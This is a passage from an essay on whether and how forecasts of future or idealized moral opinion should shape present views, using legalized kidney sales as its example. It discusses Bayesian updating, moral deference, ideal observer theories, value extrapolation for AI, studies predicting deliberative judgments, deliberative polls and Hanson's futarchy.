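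In the kidney poll example, someone who is sure that later people will condemn sales could move her own view toward theirs. She could also keep her view and change only her actions, like a hospital that thinks buying kidneys is fine but declines to start a program it will one day have to apologize for. If she thinks the later view is a mistake, she could treat the forecast as a warning and campaign to prevent the change.

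Someone who expects a revolution but can't tell its direction has fewer options, because she can't move toward a view she can't identify. She might still hold her present opinion less firmly and prefer policies that a later generation could undo. That preference is hard to apply to kidney sales, because repealing the law wouldn't give sellers their kidneys back. Not knowing the direction is probably the usual situation. *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) describes the range of values that people might come to hold as vast.

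How much the poll should matter to her also depends on her view of moral truth. If she is a moral realist, the poll is at best evidence of what is right. If she thinks each society's standards are correct for that society, the poll describes the morality of 2076 and has no bearing on what is right today. The poll would matter most if suitable judges determine what is true, but living later doesn't by itself make someone a suitable judge.

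### The view from 1400

A devout person of 1400 who was shown the present would see half-empty churches, easy divorce and men marrying men. She would admire the medicine and call the rest decline. She would not have treated even a perfect forecast of our opinions as evidence that she was wrong. We call the same history progress, but we are judging it by the values it happened to produce, and people in 2076 will presumably also see the changes that led to their values as progress.

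A commenter in *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, points out that even a random walk would look like progress from its endpoint. Suppose a society has positions on 20 moral issues, and each position moves one unit up or down at random every decade. The expected squared distance between its values now and its values n decades ago is 20n. Its values were typically about 35 units from today's six centuries ago (the square root of 1,200), about 14 a century ago, and between 4 and 5 a decade ago. People living now would see the society's values moving steadily closer to their own, while someone in 1426 who could foresee the same changes would see them moving steadily away from hers.

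The commenter doesn't believe that morality changes at random, and the surveys that Strimling and colleagues collected suggest that opinion on an issue tends to keep moving in one direction, though that direction need not be a good one. In the commenter's deliberately crude model, moral ideas spread because they sound nice, help people grow crops or survive winters, make people happier, or lead people to have more children. Practical advantages count for a lot in a poor farming village, but in a rich society an idea can spread mainly because it sounds nice. Only some of the resulting changes will be improvements, so knowing that an idea will spread tells us little about whether it is right.

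### Only the changes you would call progress

Karnofsky heard this objection often enough to write a reply, *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, in which he says it came from two kinds of critic. Some believe in objective moral truth and care only about that, whatever future people think. Others believe morality is entirely subjective, so the standards of their own time are as good as any. Karnofsky places himself between them. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his choices after learning and reflecting more.

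He answers both by saying that he uses "moral progress" only for changes the reader would count as progress, not for whatever happens next. The reader might count them because they come closer to an objective truth, because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, or for some other good reason. He expects most readers to count the growing acceptance of homosexuality, and accepts that he deeply disagrees with those who are indifferent to it. In the LessWrong discussion, he adds that he asks what his future self would think after doing the things he expects to lead to progress, and doesn't plan to defer to his future self as such.

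This refutes the charge that he arbitrarily favors later dates, but it creates another problem. Ben already opposes kidney sales, so when he reads the 2076 poll, he counts the later majority as progress and grows more confident. Anna supports kidney sales, so she counts the same majority as drift and ignores it. The poll can't correct either of them, because each accepts later opinion only when it agrees with what they already think.

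Karnofsky's wording lets a reader avoid this problem by applying the filter to the causes of a change instead of its conclusion. Before seeing any results, Anna could decide to respect a shift produced by decades of sellers' testimony and disregard one produced by an advertising campaign. The poll might then contradict her view in a way she has already agreed to take seriously. This check would have some value because, although she would still be relying on her own judgment about what improves moral thinking, she would not be relying on her judgment about kidney sales.

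It also makes it much harder to carry out. Anna now needs to know why people will have changed their minds, and the reasons are often unclear even for past changes. The commenter who proposed the random walk agrees that accepting homosexuality was a good change, but is unsure what caused it, and points out that an unreliable process can produce good results for a while. Another participant gives the example of cousin marriage, which Americans have increasingly disapproved of over the past century, apparently because of beliefs about genetic risk that are probably exaggerated. Anna would have trouble deciding whether that change counts as a result of better knowledge.

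### How far a forecast should move you

Probability theory can show how much the answer depends on these judgments. A person's credence in a claim is how likely she thinks it is to be true, from 0 to 1. Suppose someone with moderate faith in later people has a credence of 0.5 that kidney sales are wrong. She thinks there is a 0.9 chance that a majority in 2076 will endorse this claim if it is true, and a 0.6 chance if it is false.

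Suppose she learns for certain that they will. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, gives her new credence as

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

If she learns instead that they won't endorse it, the result is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

In reality she has only a forecast. Say a forecaster she trusts puts the chance of endorsement at 80%, which would be optimistic for a poll fifty years away. Assuming that the forecast tells her nothing about kidney sales except through what it says about the poll, she should weight the two results by their chances:

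0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.

So the confident forecast raised her credence only from 0.5 to 0.52, partly because she already thought there was a 75% chance that later people would endorse the claim. A forecast of 75% would not have changed her credence, and a forecast of 70% would have lowered it to 0.48, even though a 70% chance still means that later people will probably agree.

All of this depends on the figures 0.9 and 0.6, and people with different views of later generations will choose different ones. Each row below starts from a credence of 0.5.

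| Chance of endorsement if the claim is true | Chance of endorsement if it is false | Credence after certain endorsement | Credence after an 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

People in all four rows can reason correctly from the same poll and reach different conclusions. Someone enthusiastic about moral progress might choose the top row. Someone who believes in the random walk would choose the third, where later opinion carries no information. The bottom row fits the devout person of 1400, who expects later people to fall for error more easily than truth. If she hears that they will endorse a claim, she should believe it less.

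Anyone can replace such guesses about a weather app with a record by counting how often it predicted rain on days that turned out wet and on days that stayed dry. Doing the same for later generations would require a list of past moral claims marked true or false without relying on what later generations thought. We could mark the list ourselves, recording that slavery was wrong and that burning witches was wrong. But we are the later generation in those cases, so our answers would match the list because we marked it. The figures 0.9 and 0.6 are therefore our own moral judgments about how reliable other people's moral judgments are.

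### Taking somebody's word for it

Even if we knew the people of 2076 were reliable, some philosophers would think there was something wrong with adopting their view. If you tell me that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, and I believe it only because you said so, something seems amiss. There wouldn't seem to be the same problem if I took your word for where the foxes live. Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* uses this example to introduce the debate between pessimists and optimists about moral deference.

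The best-known pessimist, Alison Hills, holds that a mature person should aim to understand why things are right or wrong, which includes being able to explain the reasons in her own words and apply them to similar cases. Someone who could work out for herself whether lying is bad, but takes her pastor's word for it, may gain knowledge without this understanding. David Enoch, an optimist, describes a colleague whose judgment about war is steadier than his own. Enoch's emotions sway him easily, and after past disagreements he has often come round to the colleague's view. If deferring to the colleague would lower his risk of supporting an unjust war, it looks reckless for him to insist on thinking for himself.

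In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz draws a distinction that answers much of the pessimists' objection here. To defer is to hold a moral belief on the basis of someone else's belief. A person who only becomes less confident or suspends judgment on learning that others disagree isn't deferring, and the most plausible forms of pessimism give her no reason not to respond in these ways. The person whose credence rose from 0.5 to 0.52 was undecided before the forecast and remains undecided. It is less clear that she would avoid deferring if she learned for certain that later people will reject the claim. Her credence would then be 0.2, and she may well believe that kidney sales are acceptable with only their opinion to support her.

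Knutzen defends deference in that case too, arguing that forming a moral belief by deference is usually less troubling than sustaining it that way. A student who accepts a professor's conclusion in class and then thinks it through until she sees the reasons has done little wrong, but it is a problem if she still has no other basis for it years later. Knutzen also allows that some decisions are too urgent to wait for understanding. A legislator who has to vote on kidney sales this week could therefore rely on the 2076 poll now and study the question afterwards.

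But the student can ask her professor to explain, while the legislator has only a percentage and can't question people who don't exist yet. The legislator can take the percentage as a hint that she has missed an argument and look for it. If she finds it, the argument can persuade her and she no longer needs the poll. If she doesn't, she is in the position of Hills's churchgoer, with future people in place of the pastor.

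## Can we predict what idealized judges would conclude?

Many people who answer a poll on kidney markets in 2076 will have thought about the question for less than a minute, and some will have a sister on dialysis. Instead of predicting their answers, a forecaster could predict what an idealized judge, fully informed and in no hurry, would conclude. This judge is wiser than we are by definition, while later people might not be. But she doesn't exist, so the forecaster first has to say what she is like, and philosophers have described her in very different ways.

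### Competent people on a good day

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the American philosopher John Rawls set standards for a competent judge that a real person could meet. She needs no more than normal intelligence. She knows what an average person can be expected to know about the world, plus the facts of the case. She looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change her mind, and makes allowance for her own prejudices. She also understands the conflicting interests, either from having felt them herself or by imagining what they mean to the people who have them.

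Rawls counts only some of this judge's verdicts. She must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, and she must have looked into the facts, heard everyone concerned and felt certain of her verdict. The case must involve a real conflict, preferably a familiar and fairly easy one. Other competent judges must usually have decided similar cases the same way. She must not have reached her verdict by consciously applying an ethical theory. Rawls then looks for a few principles that would reproduce all these considered judgments, and tries the principles on harder cases.

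Kidney sales may not have produced any considered judgments of this kind. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third the other way and the rest don't know, Rawls discards all their verdicts. He would have to start from judgments nobody disputes, perhaps that a mother may give her son a kidney and that a creditor may not take one as payment. Then he would look for principles that explain both, and see whether nearly all competent judges, after discussion, accept what those principles imply about a kidney market. Competent judges exist, so somebody could assemble a panel and score a forecast of its verdict.

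### Observers who know everything

A year later Roderick Firth proposed a much more idealized judge. On his theory, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every nonmoral fact and can picture them all vividly. She has no stake in the matter and no special attachment to anyone involved, and her reactions are consistent, but she is otherwise a normal person. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's admission that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God", and objects that it is then unclear how we could know her reactions or why they should move us.

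Full-information accounts idealize the person whose life is in question instead of an outside observer. They are mostly theories of what is good for someone, and moral theories can build on them. As the philosopher Dorsey summarizes the idea, my good depends on what I would desire with, say, full information or full experience, which may differ from what I desire now. Richard Brandt's 1979 version exposes a person's desires to the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly, and endorses the ones that survive, without telling her what to want. In the 1980s, Peter Railton added a step by asking what a fully informed version of me would want the actual, uninformed me to want. A fully informed debtor might easily find another way to pay, so what she wants for herself would be a poor guide for the actual debtor, who can't. Railton's adviser therefore considers what is best for someone in the actual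 debtor's situation.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies the idea to all of humanity, to work out what a superintelligent machine should aim for. It starts with a simple case. Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this gives him box B, because that is what Fred would ask for if he knew. The proposal likewise starts from people's present wishes, including their wish to be better people, and extrapolates to what they would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had gone on developing together. The machine would act where the extrapolated wishes agree, though a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity may outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%.

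In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define such a judge precisely enough for a machine to use. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a procedure for finding its goals instead of a list of goals. As Christiano summarizes the plan in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, you take a computer emulation of a human, put it in a hypothetical environment with enormous resources, and adopt whatever values it eventually settles on. The definition specifies only one particular brain and the environment it starts in. The emulated person decides everything after that, and would probably begin by building pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. Christiano considered this the first precisely stated goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but not an adequate solution.

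A participant in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* explains that nobody would have to run the emulation, because the machine only needs to reason about what the emulation would be likely to conclude. The machine would be forecasting an idealized judge's verdict, which is the same task a human forecaster faces on the question of kidney sales.

### Too much for one mind

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. The judge is supposed to know what it is like to live each life, as well as the facts about it, and some experiences rule out others. Waiting for a kidney is frightening partly because the patient doesn't know whether one will come. A judge who knows how every case ends can't feel that fear as the patient does. She could live through each life in turn, forgetting the others each time,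 but at the end she would have to compare them from memory. Rosati adds that going through all this might change a person so much that it is unclear why her preferences should settle what is good for me.

A defender of ideal observer theories can require the judge to know less. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, notes that some versions require only full information about the case at hand. A judge of kidney markets could then do without most human experiences, but she would have to understand dialysis, debt and surgery. Someone imaginative and patient might manage that fairly well.

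This makes the judge possible, but someone has to decide which information is relevant. A buyer's supporters will want the judge to know how it feels to be attached to a machine three times a week. People who think the market degrades sellers will want her to understand humiliation, including forms that sellers don't report. Both requests are reasonable, but how much she needs to know about each experience depends on what matters morally about a sale.

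### The order of the lessons

Anna supports kidney sales and wants to know what she would think if she were better informed. She could spend a year among former sellers and then a year in a dialysis ward, or the other way round. She would learn the same facts either way. But if the first year always influences her more, her final view will depend on the order, and the definition of "fully informed" doesn't specify which order is correct.

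Order is only one of the choices. Her improved self might argue with opponents or think alone, and might lose her disgust at surgery or keep it as a source of insight. She might make her principles consistent by giving up the weakest one or the one she is least attached to. Letting the improved Anna choose doesn't help, because each way of improving her produces a different Anna, who may well approve of the method that produced her.

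Yudkowsky anticipated this and proposed ways to measure it. "Spread" is the extent to which an extrapolated wish is unpredictable, "muddle" is the extent to which it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. At a short distance, Anna would agree as soon as someone explained the conclusion; at a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious; and at a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. When spread and muddle are too great, the machine shouldn't guess, and if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the project should fail visibly and safely. A human forecaster should likewise say that there is no verdict to predict, rather than give each side a 50% chance.

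The discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* suggests that some odd things could influence a verdict. One participant worries that small early decisions by the emulated person, such as what surroundings to build, could affect everything she decides later. Another points out that someone shut in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replies that the person would at least have company and comfort, but he adds that she might start to care much more about hypothetical people after discovering that she was hypothetical herself.

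These examples show that idealized judges could disagree, but not how often they would. If almost every sensible way of improving Anna turned her against cruelty, the choice of method wouldn't matter for cruelty. It might matter a lot for kidney sales, because people who have thought carefully about them already disagree.

### Why calm?

Some traits on these lists, such as sobriety and knowledge, are uncontroversial, but calmness is less neutral than it sounds. A judge can be too calm as well as too angry, and many abolitionists were furious. When a theorist decides that anger distorts judgment about a case but compassion improves it, the decision rests partly on which verdicts each emotion tends to produce.

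Rawls warns that if we define competent judges as those who accept certain principles, we can't then support the principles by pointing out that competent judges use them. He also excludes verdicts that a judge reached by applying a principle, since they aren't a real test of that principle. He picks traits that help people find things out in any field, such as intelligence, knowledge and an open mind, which is a good way to avoid the circularity. But for sympathy and imagination he can say only that people believe them necessary for fair decisions about moral issues. He also requires the judge to give each person's interests the care she would give her own, which is very plausible but is itself a moral view.

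Deciding whose interests count also requires a moral view. Ben-Moshe develops a modest alternative to Firth's observer from the work of Adam Smith, the 18th-century philosopher and economist. Being judged by others teaches people to look at themselves from outside. They notice that their actual critics are misinformed or have something at stake, and they imagine a fairer critic, the impartial spectator. At first this spectator may share the prejudices of the society that formed it. Slaveholders, for example, could imagine a spectator who treats all slaveholders fairly but never consults the slaves. Ben-Moshe's universal spectator condemns slavery because it considers everyone an action affects. This is an improvement, and most readers will agree, but a slaveholder would dispute that the slaves' interests should count. A defender of animals would say that the universal spectator leaves out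 too many, because "everyone" here means people.

Kawall's dissertation, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), tries to identify the ideal traits in tiers, starting with healthy humans, then semi-ideal observers, then ideal ones. This starting point is less demanding because people agree more about health than about perfect judgment. But someone must still decide which human traits are healthy, and psychiatrists once listed homosexuality as a disorder in the belief that they were describing health.

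The verdicts that idealized judges reach influence which traits we require of them. Suppose a panel of calm, impartial and well-informed people approved of slavery. Most of us would conclude that the panel lacked something, perhaps sympathy, and add it to the list of required traits rather than revise our opinion of slavery. The list would still have content, because a panel chosen by it could surprise us about kidneys, where we are less sure. But we would trust the panel about kidneys partly because it agrees with us about slavery.

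O'Neil's *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* defends Rawls against the charge that his procedure is mere intuition. Rawls relies on judgments that competent people share, and O'Neil thinks some appeal to moral consensus is unavoidable. That may be right, but a consensus about slavery supports a panel's view of slavery more than its view of a legal kidney market.

### If the judges make it true

So far we have treated an idealized judge's conclusions as evidence of what is right. But in the theories that Kawall defends, an act is right because an ideal observer would approve of it.

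An 80% forecast of what people will think in 2076 moved an undecided person's credence only from 0.5 to 0.52. If the claim that sales are wrong is true exactly when ideal observers would endorse it, an 80% forecast of their endorsement should move her credence to 0.8. She no longer has to doubt the judges' reliability, but she may doubt that the forecaster has described the right judges. If she is only half sure that he has, and would stay at 0.5 if he hasn't, her credence should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

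The description also becomes harder to justify. David Enoch, who defended taking a wiser colleague's word about war, asks why a theory of this kind should idealize at all. We trust a good clock over a bad one because there is a correct time and the good clock is more likely to show it. If there is no moral fact for a calm judge to detect, it is unclear why her reactions are better than ours. Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes that philosophers who base moral truth on our responses rarely count all our actual responses, so they owe an explanation of why they privilege the ones they do.

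Sobel has replied that at least the requirement that judges be informed can be justified independently. If a seller wrongly believes that her scar will heal in a week and that the buyer will pay in full, she wants a different sale from the one she is about to get. Correcting her beliefs connects her desire with the actual sale, and requires no moral facts. This seems a good reason to make a judge better informed, but it is a weaker reason to make her calm or impartial, because an angry mother who puts her own child first need not be mistaken about anything.

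Ideal observers might also agree about some questions and disagree about others. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, concludes that moral truth would then be partly universal and partly relative to the observer. For example, there could be a fact about torture that holds for everyone, but no such fact about kidney sales. A forecaster who gave an 80% probability that kidney sales are wrong would then have made a mistake that he could never discover from evidence.

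### Nobody to ask on Tuesday

Kawall thinks we can often predict how an ideal observer would react without becoming one, just as we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. A well-informed person of good character can expect an ideal observer to condemn torture, and can give reasons for that expectation. Such a person can't be certain, but most philosophers no longer think knowledge requires certainty.

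This is convincing for torture. But people learned to predict bats by watching them and seeing when their predictions were wrong, and no one has watched an ideal observer. If one forecaster gives a 90% chance that an ideal observer would condemn kidney sales and another gives 10%, both can be well informed and decent people, and no event will ever resolve the question and determine who gets the better Brier score. Over time the forecasters can get more confident, more eloquent and more consistent with each other, but they can't find out whether their forecasts are improving.

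Some researchers have suggested getting round this by training a computer to predict people's slow judgments, reached after extended thought, research or discussion, from their quick ones. Researchers could check the predictions by letting people think for longer. If the computer learned how quick and slow judgments differ, it could then extrapolate to more thinking than anyone has done. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, from the nonprofit research organization Ought, describes an early attempt. One slow judgment can take five hours of research and deliberation, which makes a large collection very expensive, so the plan was to collect many quick judgments and few slow ones.

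### Eight minutes of thought

For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues gave volunteers two kinds of question. In the Fermi task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another (for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg). They could do arithmetic but couldn't look anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. In both tasks they answered with a probability from 0 to 1 and aimed to minimize the squared error, as with Brier's rain forecasts.

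Participants answered each question three times. In the Fermi task they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to revise it, and another 180 seconds to reach a slow judgment. The periods for Politifact were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People therefore had just over four minutes in total for each Fermi question and eight minutes for each Politifact question, though they could stop sooner. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments, most of them on the Fermi task. Half the participants in each task answered about five questions or fewer.

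The researchers then held back some of the slow judgments and tested how well several algorithms could predict them. The algorithms had to predict each person's own answer, whether or not it was correct. In one version of the test, they could train on all the remaining slow judgments. In the hardest version, only about 3% of the cases in the training data included a slow judgment, so the algorithms had to rely mainly on fast ones. The table gives the average squared error for some of the methods, where lower is better.

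| Method | Politifact, all slow judgments | Politifact, 3% | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Answers of similar people | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Regression on others' answers | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
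| The truth, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| The truth, with people's average confidence | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The best algorithms did only a little better than always guessing 50%. The typical error fell from 37 percentage points to 35 on the political statements, and from 37 to 31 on the Fermi questions. In the hardest version, which gave the algorithms almost no slow judgments to learn from, the better methods still kept more than half of their advantage on both tasks, so the quick judgments contained useful information.

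The most successful method, regression on others' answers, used only other people's answers to the same question and ignored who was answering and what the question said. As Evans and colleagues point out, an algorithm that depends on other people's judgments can't handle a question that nobody has answered yet. No ideal observer has ever answered a question, so this method can't predict what one would conclude.

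Two of the methods had access to the correct answers. One predicted that every person would give the right answer with complete confidence. It did much worse than always predicting 50%, because people hedge and make mistakes even after thinking for a while. The other predicted the average confidence people showed for true or false statements, and did well. A method trained to match people's slow judgments will therefore learn their hesitation and errors along with their insight, unless someone can tell it which is which. That is possible in these tasks because the correct answers are known.

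Evans and colleagues concluded that their data set was a poor testing ground, for three reasons. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so there was little change for an algorithm to predict. Differences between people were also hard to separate from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants may not have differed in skill at all, so the algorithms couldn't learn which people reason alike. And with fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the algorithms couldn't learn to tell from a question's wording whether people would find it hard.

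Some of these problems could be fixed with more questions, more answers per person and tasks that reward longer thought. The language models of 2018 were also very weak by present standards, and a current model that has the relevant facts would probably predict the answers in both tasks much better. Ought has since discontinued the web app that collected the data.

Moral questions would have no answer key, however much data researchers collected. A blue whale has a weight, and people's estimates of it tend to get closer when they think for longer. For political statements, Evans and colleagues used the verdicts of professional fact-checkers as the answer key. They describe these verdicts as especially slow expert judgments, but the fact-checkers were at least checking facts. If people change their minds about kidney sales between the first minute and the eighth, we have no way to check whether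 their answers improved. The researchers did start a third task with a more subjective question, asking scientists how useful a paper would be for their own research, but too few volunteers took part.

### Predicting what people say they believe

Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tested how well newer models predict people's opinions, including moral ones. They used data from a debate website where users had voted on questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal and whether there is a god. For each of 5,775 users, they gave a model the oldest 80% of the user's votes and asked it to predict the rest. Sometimes they also told the model the user's age, income, religion and politics.

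Random guessing would score about 50%. With no information about the user, nine language models averaged 50.5%. Past votes raised this to 56.5%, personal details to 56.0%, and both together to 57.8%. The best model reached 63.5%. Religious beliefs were the easiest to predict. For politics and religion, personal details helped a good deal, and adding past votes helped little more.

All nine models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the largest current models might do considerably better. The task is also far from predicting what an idealized judge would conclude. A website user may vote after an evening of careful reading or after a glance at the title, and the predictions don't distinguish the two. If a model predicts a user's view of euthanasia from his religion and income, it is using the kind of influence that Rawls wanted his judges to notice and correct for.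 To predict the user's considered judgment, a model would have to predict which of those influences would weaken after he had thought about them.

### A long weekend near Dallas

Deliberative polls, devised by the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, come closer to showing what informed people would think. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants discuss the issues in small moderated groups and put questions to experts who disagree. The organizers then survey them again.

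In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend, in a project called America in One Room. The participants discussed proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group stayed home and answered the same questions before and after the weekend, so the researchers could separate the effects of the event from those of the news.

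Some opinions changed a lot. Before the event, 79% of Republicans wanted to require undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally, and afterwards 40% did. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Few of the yearly changes in the surveys that Strimling and colleagues tried to predict were nearly this large, which suggests that ordinary polls can be a poor guide to what the same people would think after a few days' discussion.

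Forecasters could test their predictions on a deliberative poll about kidney sales. On Thursday they could predict what share of participants would support a legal market when polled on Sunday, and by Monday they would know how close they were. The result would also deserve some attention, because the participants would have met people on both sides and heard answers to their questions.

The participants would still fall well short of Firth's observer, or even of Rawls's judges. Somebody has to write the briefing papers, and giving equal space to waiting lists and to exploitation implies a view about how much each matters. Participants may also give way to confident speakers or drift toward whatever seems reasonable in a friendly group. By varying the moderators and materials, organizers can at least find out how much the outcome depends on them.

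### Beyond the longest reflection

A forecaster who has judgments from the first minute, the eighth minute and the fourth day could look for a pattern in how opinions change and extrapolate it. Suppose support for a legal kidney market is 60% after one minute of thought, 55% after ten minutes and 50% after a hundred. One forecaster expects support to keep falling by five points each time the minutes of thought increase tenfold. She predicts 45% after a thousand minutes, which is about two working days, and 35% after a hundred thousand, which is about a year of full-time work. Another thinks people have met the main arguments by the hundredth minute and predicts 50% at both points.

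Their forecasts fit the existing data equally well. A two-day deliberative poll would show which of them was right about opinion after a thousand minutes of thought. This would be a real test, because the forecasters made their predictions before anyone had thought for that long. The poll would provide weaker evidence about opinion after a year. Support might fall during the two days but start to recover in the third month, when people find a reply to the argument that had moved them, and the poll would end too early to show this.

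Somebody could pay a few hundred people to spend a year thinking about kidney sales and settle that disagreement too, though each judgment would take about 1,700 hours instead of five. The two forecasters could then disagree about what people would conclude after ten years. Forecasts can be checked only up to the longest reflection in the data, and an idealized judge is by definition somewhere beyond it. She also knows every nonmoral fact and how it feels to be everyone involved. A person who thinks about kidney sales for a year won't know all that, however much she learns, and the change in her opinions over that year may not point toward what the idealized judge would conclude.

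## What is settled by voting on values and betting on beliefs?

In Robin Hanson's futarchy, voters decide which consequences matter and how much, and traders forecast those consequences. If kidney sales were legal, for example, traders could bet on how many patients would die waiting and how many sellers would fall ill. Those bets could be settled, unlike a bet about what an ideal observer thinks of kidney sales.

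### How trades become a forecast

Suppose an exchange offers a contract that pays $1 if the kidney waiting list is shorter in five years and nothing if it isn't. At a price of 70 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 80% expects to profit by buying, and someone who thinks it is 60% expects to profit by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until few people expect to profit by moving it further. If the price settles at 70 cents, it amounts to a forecast of about a 70% chance, made by people who lose money when they are wrong. A contract can also pay in proportion to a number, such as $1 for every point on a health index, and its price is a forecast of the index.

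In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, Hanson says he trusts such prices because people who know they aren't experts stay out, and people who wrongly think they are experts lose their money and leave. His longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), cites evidence that betting markets beat major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight.

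Prediction markets are not always more accurate than other forecasting methods. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares forecasts of central banks' interest-rate decisions by the company's own forecasters and by Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. Good Judgment's forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135, against 0.159 for Polymarket (lower is better). Good Judgment has an interest in that result, but the magazine Asterisk (2026) also found no proof that the big exchanges are more accurate than older forecasting methods. About 90% of the trading on Kalshi, another large exchange, is on sports.

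In a conditional market, the exchange cancels every trade unless a stated condition is met. Suppose a contract pays $1 for every point on a national welfare index in ten years, and trades stand only if the country legalizes kidney sales. You buy at $98. If the country legalizes sales and the index reaches 104, you receive $104. If the country keeps the ban, you get your $98 back. You can gain or lose money only if sales become legal, so the price you are willing to pay should depend only on what you expect the index to be in that case. The market price is therefore a forecast of welfare if sales are legalized. A second market, whose trades stand only if the ban remains, gives a forecast of welfare under the ban.

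### Hanson's division of labor

In a futarchy, the legislature passes a law that defines national welfare and appoints agencies to measure it. Hanson calls the measure GDP+, because it might start with national income and add lifespan, leisure, the environment and happiness. When someone proposes a policy, traders bet on GDP+ in two markets, one for if the policy is adopted and one for if it isn't. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, the policy becomes law at once, and the exchange cancels the trades in the second. "Clearly" might mean that the difference stayed at least twice the usual gap between buyers' and sellers' offers for two weeks. When the agencies later publish GDP+, the exchange pays the holders of the remaining contracts.

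Hanson gives three assumptions that make voting on values and betting on beliefs attractive: democracies fail mainly because they don't gather enough of the available information, speculative markets are the best institutions we know for gathering it, and we can tell afterward whether a nation is rich and happy or poor and miserable. He thinks many countries are poor because they adopted policies that experts already knew were bad. Voters have little incentive to learn what experts know, and experts put in charge might serve their own interests.

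Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy gathers both values and information. He thinks it gathers information badly, so he would change that part and "leave the value part alone". In the paper, he adds that the legislature could be slower and less expert than today's if value judgments take less expertise and change more slowly than beliefs about policy. These are good reasons to take forecasting away from voters, but Hanson gives no reason to think that voters judge values well.

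### Three points of health, five of fairness

Suppose the legislature defines welfare as

welfare = health + w × fairness.

The health index rises when people live longer in good health. The fairness index falls when the poor bear more of the risks that benefit others. The weight, w, is how many health points one fairness point is worth. Traders expect legalization to raise the health index by 3 points and lower the fairness index by 5.

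| Forecast | Ban | Legal market | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 70 | 73 | +3 |
| Fairness | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Welfare if w = 0.5 | 100 | 100.5 | +0.5 |
| Welfare if w = 0.7 | 112 | 111.5 | −0.5 |

The country legalizes kidney sales if the weight on fairness is 0.5, provided the gap is steady enough to count as clear, and keeps the ban if the weight is 0.7. The result changes at 0.6, where a gain of 3 points in health offsets a loss of 5 in fairness. The traders may be right about both indices in either case, but only voters decide the moral question of how much a gain in health can excuse a loss of fairness.

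Voters also have to decide what the indices count. When a debtor sells a kidney, a fairness index might fall because only poor people make such sales, or rise because the debtor at least gets paid. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that futarchy requires choosing objectives and measurable outcomes that embody them, and that a handful of people may make these choices even if a routine vote approves them.

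People who think that selling organs is wrong in itself can also vote for a definition of welfare that reflects their view. Hanson allows the definition to count actions that voters consider bad apart from their results, and he suggests protecting rights by giving violations a large negative weight. The legislature could subtract a thousandth of a point for every kidney sold. If traders expected 1,000 sales, that would turn the gain of 0.5 into a loss of 0.5. The loss would depend on the legislature's decision to penalize sales as well as on the traders' forecast. Hanson wants courts to reject definitions written merely to get a particular policy adopted. He concedes that if they failed to, futarchy would turn back into something like ordinary democracy.

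### Cause or sign?

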